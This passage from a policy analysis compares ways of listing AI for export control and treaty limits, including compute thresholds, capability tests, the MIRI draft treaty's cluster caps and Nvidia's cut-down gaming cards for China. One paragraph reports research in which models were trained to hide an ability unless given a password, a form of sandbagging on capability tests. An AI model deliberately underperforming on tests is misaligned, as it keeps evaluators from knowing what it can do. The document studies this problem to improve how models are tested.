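Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a threshold. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. One example is Llama 3 8B, which ranked above Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard of open models. Based on the published numbers of weights and tokens, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, so the higher-ranked model used roughly a fifth of the compute. If governments use thresholds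 anyway, Hooker recommends that they adjust the number automatically and combine it with other measures of risk.

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reports a related objection to the EU's threshold, that general-purpose models of any size can produce misinformation and bias. This is a good argument against using a compute threshold to regulate those harms, but it matters less for an export list, which is meant to address weapons and cyberattacks.

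Developments in 2025 gave both sides some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the AI Diffusion Rule, was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies evidently still thought such large runs were worth the money. But Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training. OpenAI has not published either figure, which limits how well anyone can test the proxy on the newest models.

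Hooker's examples weaken the case for an export control more than the case for a filter. If a filter flags a harmless model, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork. Under Entry 4E091, by contrast, BIS would normally refuse to let the weights of a model over the threshold go to a company from India or Brazil. Note 2 could exempt a weak model, but the entry had no way to cover a dangerous model that had used less compute. Heim and Koessler's argument supports looking more closely at large models, but it does not justify refusing exports on the basis of compute alone.

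### Thresholds for developers in Europe, California and New York

Several laws use training compute in a way closer to what Heim and Koessler propose. They impose duties on the developer, and none requires a licence to send weights abroad.

| Law | Threshold | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 | 10^26 or more, unpublished models only | Licence to export the weights | January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced |
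| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Published safety framework and incident reports for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

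A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. It can therefore correct the threshold's errors in both directions, which BIS could not do under 4E091.

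The rules also differ on open models. 4E091 exempted published models, while the EU treats open and closed models alike once they are in the systemic-risk category. California's definition has no exemption for published weights either. This makes sense for laws about what developers do before release, because a company can test a model and write a safety report whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

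Lawmakers have treated modified models in different ways. California counts the original training together with the developer's later fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The s1 fine-tuning used less than a thousandth of one per cent. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, which would also have excluded s1.

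### Listing by tested capability

An entry could instead describe what a model can do, as the 2023 executive order did in defining a dual-use foundation model. BIS's proposed reporting rule of 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, repeats the definition, which includes any sufficiently large and general model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious security risk. This is close to what governments worry about, but an exporter cannot apply it the way a chip distributor applies TPP, because the definition doesn't specify how high performance must be or how easy the modification. In practice, the order relied on the 10^26 threshold for its reporting duties.

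A test score could serve as a parameter if two laboratories testing the same weights got nearly the same result. An exam with fixed questions and answers comes close to meeting this condition. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A government could list models that score above a chosen threshold.

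The score does not measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Measuring that requires a trial in which some volunteers do laboratory work with the model and others do it without. More realistic tests are usually harder to repeat, and these trials take weeks or months and give results that vary with the volunteers. They therefore suit a detailed assessment of one model better than a list that exporters must apply to hundreds.

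The o3 puzzle results show that an entry would also have to fix how much computation a model may use during the test and what tools it may have. The questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train on them, so an official laboratory would have to run the test. BIS already requires independent tests for H200-class chips sold to China, but those tests are done on finished chips, whereas a model developer needs to know before a training run whether it will be allowed to sell the result abroad.

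An export list based on test scores would give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones, and a model can be trained to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. A laboratory testing a model would therefore need the weights and permission to fine-tune them. For a similar problem with chips, BIS used the highest speed in the maker's literature, and an entry for models could use the highest score the developer has advertised. That would not help with tests of dangerous abilities that no company advertises.

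Companies that test models against their own capability thresholds often get inconclusive results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Such a result is enough for a cautious company to act on, but not for a prosecutor who has to prove that someone exported a listed item.

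### China's listing by function

China restricts exports of some AI software without any threshold. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. They added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis, and speech recognition and other AI interface technology. A company needs a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad, so a sale of TikTok that included its recommendation algorithm would have needed Beijing's approval.

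The description covers a recommendation algorithm whatever its training compute, number of weights or test score, so it will not go out of date when models improve, and retraining an algorithm does not take it off the list. As written, the description covers a small online shop's software as well as ByteDance's. Officials decide which cases matter, and a company cannot predict their decision from a data sheet.

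China's control-list entry covering TikTok's recommendation algorithm gave Beijing a say in negotiations between private companies over the app's American business. When that business moved to a new joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent, and the venture announced that it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The entry worked because the algorithm was a secret held by one company that Chinese officials could supervise. It would not have given Beijing this influence if anyone could have downloaded the algorithm.

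American officials see less danger in recommendation software, and BIS exempted it from the remote-access rule to avoid restricting ordinary business. China listed it to keep control of a valuable product, but both governments define the technology by what it does.

### Files that anyone can copy

A licence requirement works best when an item has to pass through a port or come from one of a few suppliers. A trillion model weights of 8 bits each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of a chip, because the owner still has the original.

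The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for its presumption of denial, since one diversion could make a model permanently available to a terrorist group. It set security standards to prevent the first leak. According to AGORA, operators had to keep listed weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. Any interface fast enough for the weights to leak out within six months had to be a narrow, reviewed API. For the one-terabyte model, this rule covers any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

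These precautions can protect a closed model, but not once its weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people had already downloaded them and were building on them. The largest model took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, so none of the thresholds in the table would have covered it.

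4E091 did not cover models whose weights had been deliberately published. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could lawfully have published them for everyone, including buyers in China. Few companies would have given away a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so commercial interest would have done more than 4E091 to keep such weights secret.

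The American government had faced this problem before with encryption software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Closing the exemption for published weights would bring back such disputes and raise the added question of whether American free-speech law protects a file of numbers that no person can read.

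## Tiered limits on chips and compute in proposed AI treaties

The laws on model weights and training compute each apply only within one country or the EU. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would cap the computing power anyone in the world may use to train a model. No government has adopted one, but the drafts contain thresholds, duties and procedures for changing them, so one can compare them as control lists.

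The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to do it safely. A conference version with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026.

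Three other proposals use fewer provisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty with two thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which large training runs may continue as long as auditors find the risk acceptable. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, 2024) is a plan that relies on licences.

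| Draft | What it lists | Tiers | Duty in each tier | Who may change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training | Operations in a training run | Up to 10^22 | None | Head of a technical body, for 30 days; after that the United States and China must both agree |
| | | Above 10^22, up to 10^24 | Report in advance; approval by American and Chinese inspectors | |
| | | Above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Ban | |
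| MIRI draft, chips | Combined speed of a cluster | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | None, if the owner does not use the chips for banned training | Same |
| | | Above 16 | Declared and monitored facility | |
| Global compute cap (2023) | Operations used to develop a model | Above 10^21, up to 10^24 | Proof of safeguards | Yearly conference reviews them; a future agency adjusts them |
| | | Above 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use | |
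| Conditional treaty (2025) | Operations used in training | One threshold, without a number | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Government AI safety institutes |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Training runs, large data centres, new uses of licensed models | Thresholds left to a regulator | A licence for each | The regulator |

Other proposals set the first training threshold at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. None of these exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25.

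### Clusters of more than 16 H100s

The MIRI draft limits training and chips separately, and inspectors would enforce the training limit mainly by monitoring the chips. Any set of AI chips with more combined speed than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster". This threshold is 253,440 TPP, about one forty-seventh of the 12 million aggregate TPP in the American remote-access rule. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same job. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so the bandwidth test should not group private computers together.

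H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers reach the limit exactly, and a third would put the owner over it. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has about ten times the permitted speed.

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers, and update that register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction.

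Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if they accept monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 would generally move into larger buildings, but their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips run existing models and do not train new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to check the declared result. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

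Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so small a cluster would need a long time to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They assume that training achieves half of that speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

These assumptions rightly favour a treaty violator. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would take five years. The next table applies the same assumptions to other clusters and adds the proposed deadline for authorities to register clusters of each size.

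| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips down to 16, each deadline falls at about the time a hidden cluster of that size would reach the ceiling if it started on the first day. The schedule therefore matches the risk well, but it conflicts with the article that gives countries 120 days for all covered clusters, so negotiators would have to choose between them. The longer period is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be hard to find.

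Someone could also hide several clusters of 16. Ten of them working on one model would reach the ceiling in 73 days. The definition covers these clusters because they are networked for the same job, but the rule would help only if somebody found them. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that work across scattered sites.

### Three bands of training compute

The draft lets anyone train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the government must report the run before it begins and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist, and the technical body can demand copies of the model during training or order a pause. Above 10^24,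 the draft bans training, although the body may authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

Operations count either as their 16-bit equivalent or one for one, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting shorter ones. A developer could therefore argue that four 8-bit operations make one FLOP, which would allow four times as many 8-bit operations under the same limit.

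A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to post-training, which means further training after a model's first large run. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. For DeepSeek's V3, 10^23 operations would cover about 450 billion tokens of extra training, or 3 per cent of the original amount.

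The limits apply to a "training run", but the definitions do not specify whether successive runs on one model are added together. A laboratory could train an open model for six days on 16 H100s, save the result and resume from there the next week. Each run would stay below 10^22 and need no approval, but a year of them would total more than 4 × 10^23. The drafters could copy the rule in 4E091, the removed American entry for weights, which avoided this problem by counting all of a model's training together.

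The draft's bands do not cover fine-tuning that uses little compute. The s1 experiment greatly improved an open model's performance in mathematics with at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, one four-hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins.

### Why the ceiling is below current practice

A ceiling of 10^24 is about 1/400 of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which xAI released nine months before the draft. It is also below the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, a cheap model by the standards of the large companies.

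Scher and colleagues start from the premise that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They think setting the limit too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low would mean losing some useful products. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Models trained with about 10^24 operations seemed safe with the methods of 2025. A ceiling at that level also leaves a margin for better methods, which get more ability out of the same number of operations.

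Timing is another reason. If a company has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of improving AI, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. Monitoring use is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously need such controls, so their draft leaves people free to run them. That judgement has to be true of every model that exists when the agreement takes effect.

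Models at the lower threshold of 10^22 have seemed harmless, and a hobbyist would not accidentally do a training run that takes a week on half a million dollars' worth of chips. Allowing supervised training between the two thresholds would also let the technical body see how capable small models are becoming.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons. These treaties are good evidence that governments sometimes give up things they own. They are weaker support for the specific limit proposed, because admirals knew what a battleship could do, whereas the danger of a model trained with 10^25 operations is disputed. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study.

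### Chip factories and sales

Limits on existing clusters would soon become ineffective if factories kept making untracked chips. The MIRI draft would therefore require the technical body to track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. The body would monitor logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory it cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

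Sales follow tiers of their own:

| Item | To another member | To a country outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Approval by consensus of the United States and China | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips of the 28 nm generation or later, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

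Chipmaking equipment faces stricter rules than chips because a chip is useful for a few years and a factory for many more. Without those stricter rules, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and some growth but prevents stockpiling.

The last row of the table covers a great deal of trade. Cars, televisions and household appliances use 28 nm chips, and the draft would require authorisation to send any of these chips to a non-member. Their makers pose no obvious risk, so the row seems to serve mainly as pressure to join. The American definition of advanced chipmaking, which begins at 16/14 nm, is much narrower.

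### Who may change a number

The Coalition Technical Body would have a Director-General and divisions for chip tracking, research controls and other tasks. It would test models trained in the monitored band and use the results to propose new thresholds. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the Director-General, make decisions by consensus and be able to add members. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

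If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This process suits a fast-moving technology much better than those of the chemical treaty, where a change to the schedules can take 360 days, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, where a change can take three years.

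Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them, but it also makes them harder to tighten. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 after a discovery that reduces the compute needed for training, and China or the United States disagreed, the old ceiling would return after a month, even if all the other members wanted the lower one. Those members also have no vote on amendments. They may send recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

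Miotti's proposal would give more countries a say in the thresholds but does not set out a procedure for changing them. All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which he expects to fall. An international agency would have the power to adjust them, but members promise only to negotiate its creation. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

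The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would leave the compute threshold and the method of counting to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and other countries. The institutes could add measures besides compute. This keeps a threshold that may become outdated out of the treaty, but governments would be signing without knowing which models it covers. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. They do not explain how institutes from rival countries would settle a disagreement about the threshold.

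According to the same review, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) favors measuring training compute over counting a model's weights, because regulators can monitor compute more easily. It also suggests measures of the amount and quality of training data as a subject for later work.

### A university, a hospital and a room of gaming cards

The drafts have very different effects on people who have no intention of building superintelligence.

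MIRI's *Summary* of its draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each could therefore keep them on campus. If it bought a third, it would probably have to move all three to a declared facility and use them remotely. Most student projects would still need no approval. Training a model with 7 billion weights reaches 10^22 operations only after about 240 billion tokens. For a longer run, the laboratory would need to wait for the two inspectors.

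Under Miotti's draft, the university's duties would begin at 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in less than a day. The university would then have to show that it follows safeguards such as probabilistic risk assessments and outside audits, a heavy burden for a small research model. The conditional treaty would impose no duties on the university if the safety institutes chose a threshold near those in present laws. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence only above the regulator's thresholds.

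Suppose a hospital uses DeepSeek's V3 to summarise patients' notes. The model fits on a single server with eight H200s, which count as about eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would let the hospital run this server without monitoring, and train the model further on up to about 45 billion tokens of its own records without approval. A hospital group with three such servers in one building would be over the limit, and inspectors would ask what the chips were being used for. The draft provides for less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and restrictions on what inspectors may take away, which would be important for medical records.

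Miotti's draft would make the same hospital delete the model. It bans the "possession and use" of systems above 10^24 operations as well as their development, and V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24. It makes no exception for existing models. Anyone with a copy on a hard drive would be in breach, so the ban would be very hard to enforce. The conditional treaty puts its main duties on developers. It would affect the hospital only if the hospital rented computing power, because cloud providers would report each customer's use. *A Narrow Path* could require a licence for adapting a licensed model to a new use.

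Gaming cards are the hardest case for the MIRI draft. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of an H100's, so 48 of them in one room exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. An ordinary internet café would fall below the threshold, since a hundred cheaper RTX 4060s come to about six H100-equivalents. But a video-game tournament hall with 60 RTX 4090s would be a covered cluster, and its owner could hardly move the computers to a declared data centre and have players connect remotely.

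Miotti's definition of "advanced hardware" is broader still, covering chips that can be used to build systems above 10^21 operations. One RTX 4090 could perform that many 16-bit operations in about five months. Members would have to report "large concentrations" of such hardware, but he gives no figure for "large". Under the conditional treaty, the players' cards would matter only if someone used them for a very large training run.

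### Similarities to the chemical schedules

Scher and colleagues take several procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention and structure their limits similarly. In both texts, duties increase with quantity, and reporting starts well below the main threshold. It starts at a tenth of the inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and at a hundredth of the ceiling for training runs. Trade with countries outside the agreement faces the strictest rules, and the technical details are in annexes that members can change without renegotiating the whole text. Scher and colleagues shorten the Convention's deadline for answering another member's concerns from ten days to five, and lengthen the notice for withdrawal from 90 days to a year.

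The chemical weapons treaty and the MIRI draft treat purpose very differently. Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, so the schedules only help inspectors decide where to look. The MIRI draft infers purpose from quantity, and AI development that exceeds its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained a translation model above the limits without authorisation could not defend itself by showing that it only wanted to translate. This makes violations easier to prove, but it relies entirely on the limits being set correctly, whereas the chemical treaty still bans a weapon that its schedules have missed. The draft's first article does contain a general ban on developing superintelligence, but in practice inspectors would have little evidence to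 act on below the thresholds, because nobody can tell from a small training run what it may lead to.

The rule for surprise inspections also differs. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft requires the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. To compensate, the draft has the two countries monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. Smaller members would depend on what the two chose to share.

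Miotti says he also drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but his treaty leaves the creation of an inspectorate to later talks, whereas the convention created one in its own text. The conditional treaty has a single threshold and no ban, so it shares little with the schedules except declarations and inspections.

### Objections to the limits

The cluster limit follows from the training ceiling. A critic could call both too low, because companies have trained models with 10^26 operations without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform that many. Raising the limit to 64 chips would still keep such a model 50 years away. However, 64 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in six months, which is too soon if that is the level to prevent. Anyone who thinks that models of 10^26 operations are safe should therefore want both limits raised. Scher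 and colleagues would answer that large models have been harmless so far because they were not yet capable enough, and that nobody will know in advance which model will be.

Others may find the limits too generous because the draft lets data centres keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors could use 100,000 H100s to pass the ceiling in three hours and reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be safer in one respect, but they do not think the extra time is clearly worth the loss of useful AI. They rely on monitoring and on other countries being willing to intervene. They also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable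 each other's clusters.

A limit on operations could also fail if someone finds a way to build dangerous AI with far fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say they see no way to avoid it. If they are right, a list of chips and training runs cannot achieve their aim on its own. Forbidden research is also much harder to define with objective parameters than chips or training runs, and the draft leaves its boundaries to the technical body.

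The same body would have to define "AI chip". The draft describes one as a circuit designed primarily for AI computation. Hardware made for other purposes may also count if someone can repurpose it effectively, and an annex is meant to give a more precise definition. Scher and colleagues say that no sharp line separates AI chips from others, so their cluster limit depends on total speed. They compare the missing annexes to the inspection details that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

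This works reasonably well for clusters but less well for factories, where someone must decide which chips to track before they are connected. The commentary suggests looking for large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. An RTX 4090 has the circuits but uses ordinary graphics memory, so it could leave the factory untracked and still count towards a covered cluster in the tournament hall. The annex would have to settle whether to track such chips, and whether every shop that sells gaming computers must keep records of its customers.

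The agreement could make things worse if cautious countries stop while reckless ones stay out and continue. MIRI concedes that a pause without worldwide membership cannot remove the danger entirely, and lists other problems: researchers may move abroad, members may carry on forbidden work through a non-member, and monitoring outsiders costs money that small countries would rather not spend.

Its main answer is that outsiders would lack chips, because so few companies can design and make them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it almost impossible to make competitive AI hardware, and its existing chips would wear out. Members would get access to the coalition's data centres, while non-members would face sanctions and bans on selling AI services. This argument is persuasive for most countries, but it assumes that the two largest AI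 powers agree first. Scher and colleagues saw no political will for that in 2025, and they still describe it as missing in their July 2026 version.

The draft permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never signed, if they have credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence. It bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The draft also has members promise not to retaliate against each other for such strikes, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, so a non-member would be free to treat a strike as an act of war.

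## Can a list leave ordinary commerce alone?

Answering critics of its first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it aimed to restrict trade where security required it "while not impairing trade for civil applications". A list can do that only if dangerous uses require different hardware or models from ordinary ones, the difference shows in a measurable property, and sellers can't cheaply change a product so that the list no longer covers it. If any of these conditions fails, the list will cover ordinary products, miss dangerous ones, or both, and moving the threshold will reduce one error by increasing the other.

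Computers were a doubtful case for control lists from the start. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that ordinary laptops could run software for managing a battlefield. Simulating a nuclear explosion required both a fast computer and data from real tests, which few countries had. Fast computers helped weapons programmes, but weather services used them too, so having one did not distinguish a weapons programme from a civilian user.

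### Gaming cards just above and just below 4,800

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 4090 in 2022 for computer gamers. Its chip also has circuits for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which games use to sharpen images and generate extra frames. These circuits can perform 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. That is 10 per cent above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800, so from November 2023 exporters needed a licence or a licence exception to ship the card to China.

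Nvidia then made a version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090D. It has 114 active processor blocks, compared with 128 in the RTX 4090, according to WhatPSU's *The China exclusive GeForce RTX 4090D by NVIDIA has been released*. At the same clock speed, the RTX 4090D's TPP is about 4,707, or 2 per cent below the limit. Nvidia added limits in the firmware and drivers to keep buyers from restoring the full speed, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reports that it also restricted overclocking (running a chip faster than its rating). Jon Peddie Research objected that a data centre could buy 12 per cent more cards.

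With the next generation, Nvidia hardly had to change what gamers pay for. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* describes the RTX 5090D as almost identical to the RTX 5090, down to the clock speeds, except that its advertised AI speed is 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352. Both figures are for 4-bit operations and include the doubling from skipping zeros, so the TPP is found by halving the advertised speed to remove that doubling, then multiplying by four for the bit length.

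| Card | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming, China | 4,707 | 7.7 | No |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes |
| RTX 5090D | Gaming, China | 4,750 | 6.3 | No |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,936 | 6.6 | Yes |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,564 | 8.7 | No |

Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip so that China could continue AI work, she would control it "the very next day" (Vermes, 2023, *Nvidia faces backlash from the US government for modifying GPUs for export*). But the RTX 4090D stayed off the list. A later clarification of the rules did not affect it either (Tom's Hardware, *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*), and the November 2026 rule left the chips' technical parameters unchanged (Greenberg Traurig, 2026,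 *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*).

### Designed or marketed for data centres

Every card in the table has a performance density above 5.92, the level at which 3A090.a covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The RTX 4090D, RTX 5090D and RTX 4070 Ti are outside the entry only because Nvidia does not design or market them for data centres. BIS added the data-centre criterion so that the density test would not cover more consumer chips as they improved.

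Nvidia's L4 and RTX 4070 Ti use the same die, but shipping the L4 to China requires a licence, while shipping the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, does not. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives both cards a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,936. Nvidia's advertised speed for the RTX 4070 Ti implies a TPP of about 2,564, which makes it a third faster than the L4.

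A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and area, but it cannot tell from the chip how the maker markets it. The maker can also change the marketing without changing the chip. Nvidia's software licence forbids the use of its GeForce drivers in most data centres, which supports its claim that the cards are for gamers, but the licence does not physically prevent data centres from using them.

Design is somewhat easier to check than marketing. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, said BIS could treat a product as designed for data centres based on its technical characteristics, whatever its maker called it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an RTX 4070 Ti in a slim housing with a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the machine. Gaming cards usually have large open fans that suit a desktop case but take up too much room in a server. However, the cooler is the easiest part of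 a card to replace. In late 2023 the trade press published pictures of Chinese workshops taking the chips out of RTX 4090s and putting them on boards with blowers for AI servers.

How the list classifies a card does not depend on what the buyer plans to do with it. If a Chinese cloud company fills a data hall with RTX 4090Ds, they are still classified as gaming cards. An exporter who knows about the hall may need a licence under the older supercomputer rule, since about 2,700 of these cards reach 200 petaflops at 32 bits, but that rule is an end-use control and depends on what the exporter knows.

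Consumer chips with a total processing performance above 4,800, such as the RTX 4090, can go to China under the Notified Advanced Computing exception if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not object. The seller needs a written purchase order and may not sell to a military user. Under BIS guidance, the seller must also submit a data sheet or similar document showing whether the product is for data centres or consumers, and may name only one end user. A distributor may not be a party to the transaction. These terms suit a film studio that orders fifty cards, but not gaming cards in general, which reach thousands of unknown players through distributors and shops. This probably explains why Nvidia preferred to make a slower card.

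### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Earlier limits on computer speed had also covered products that ordinary people buy. In August 1999, Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with designers. Its vector unit could perform eight operations on 32-bit numbers in each clock cycle, or 3.6 billion per second at 450 megahertz. The export formula counted each as two thirds of a 64-bit operation, which gave the computer a score of roughly 2,400 MTOPS. Exporters had to notify the government of sales to China and other Tier 3 countries when a computer scored above 2,000.

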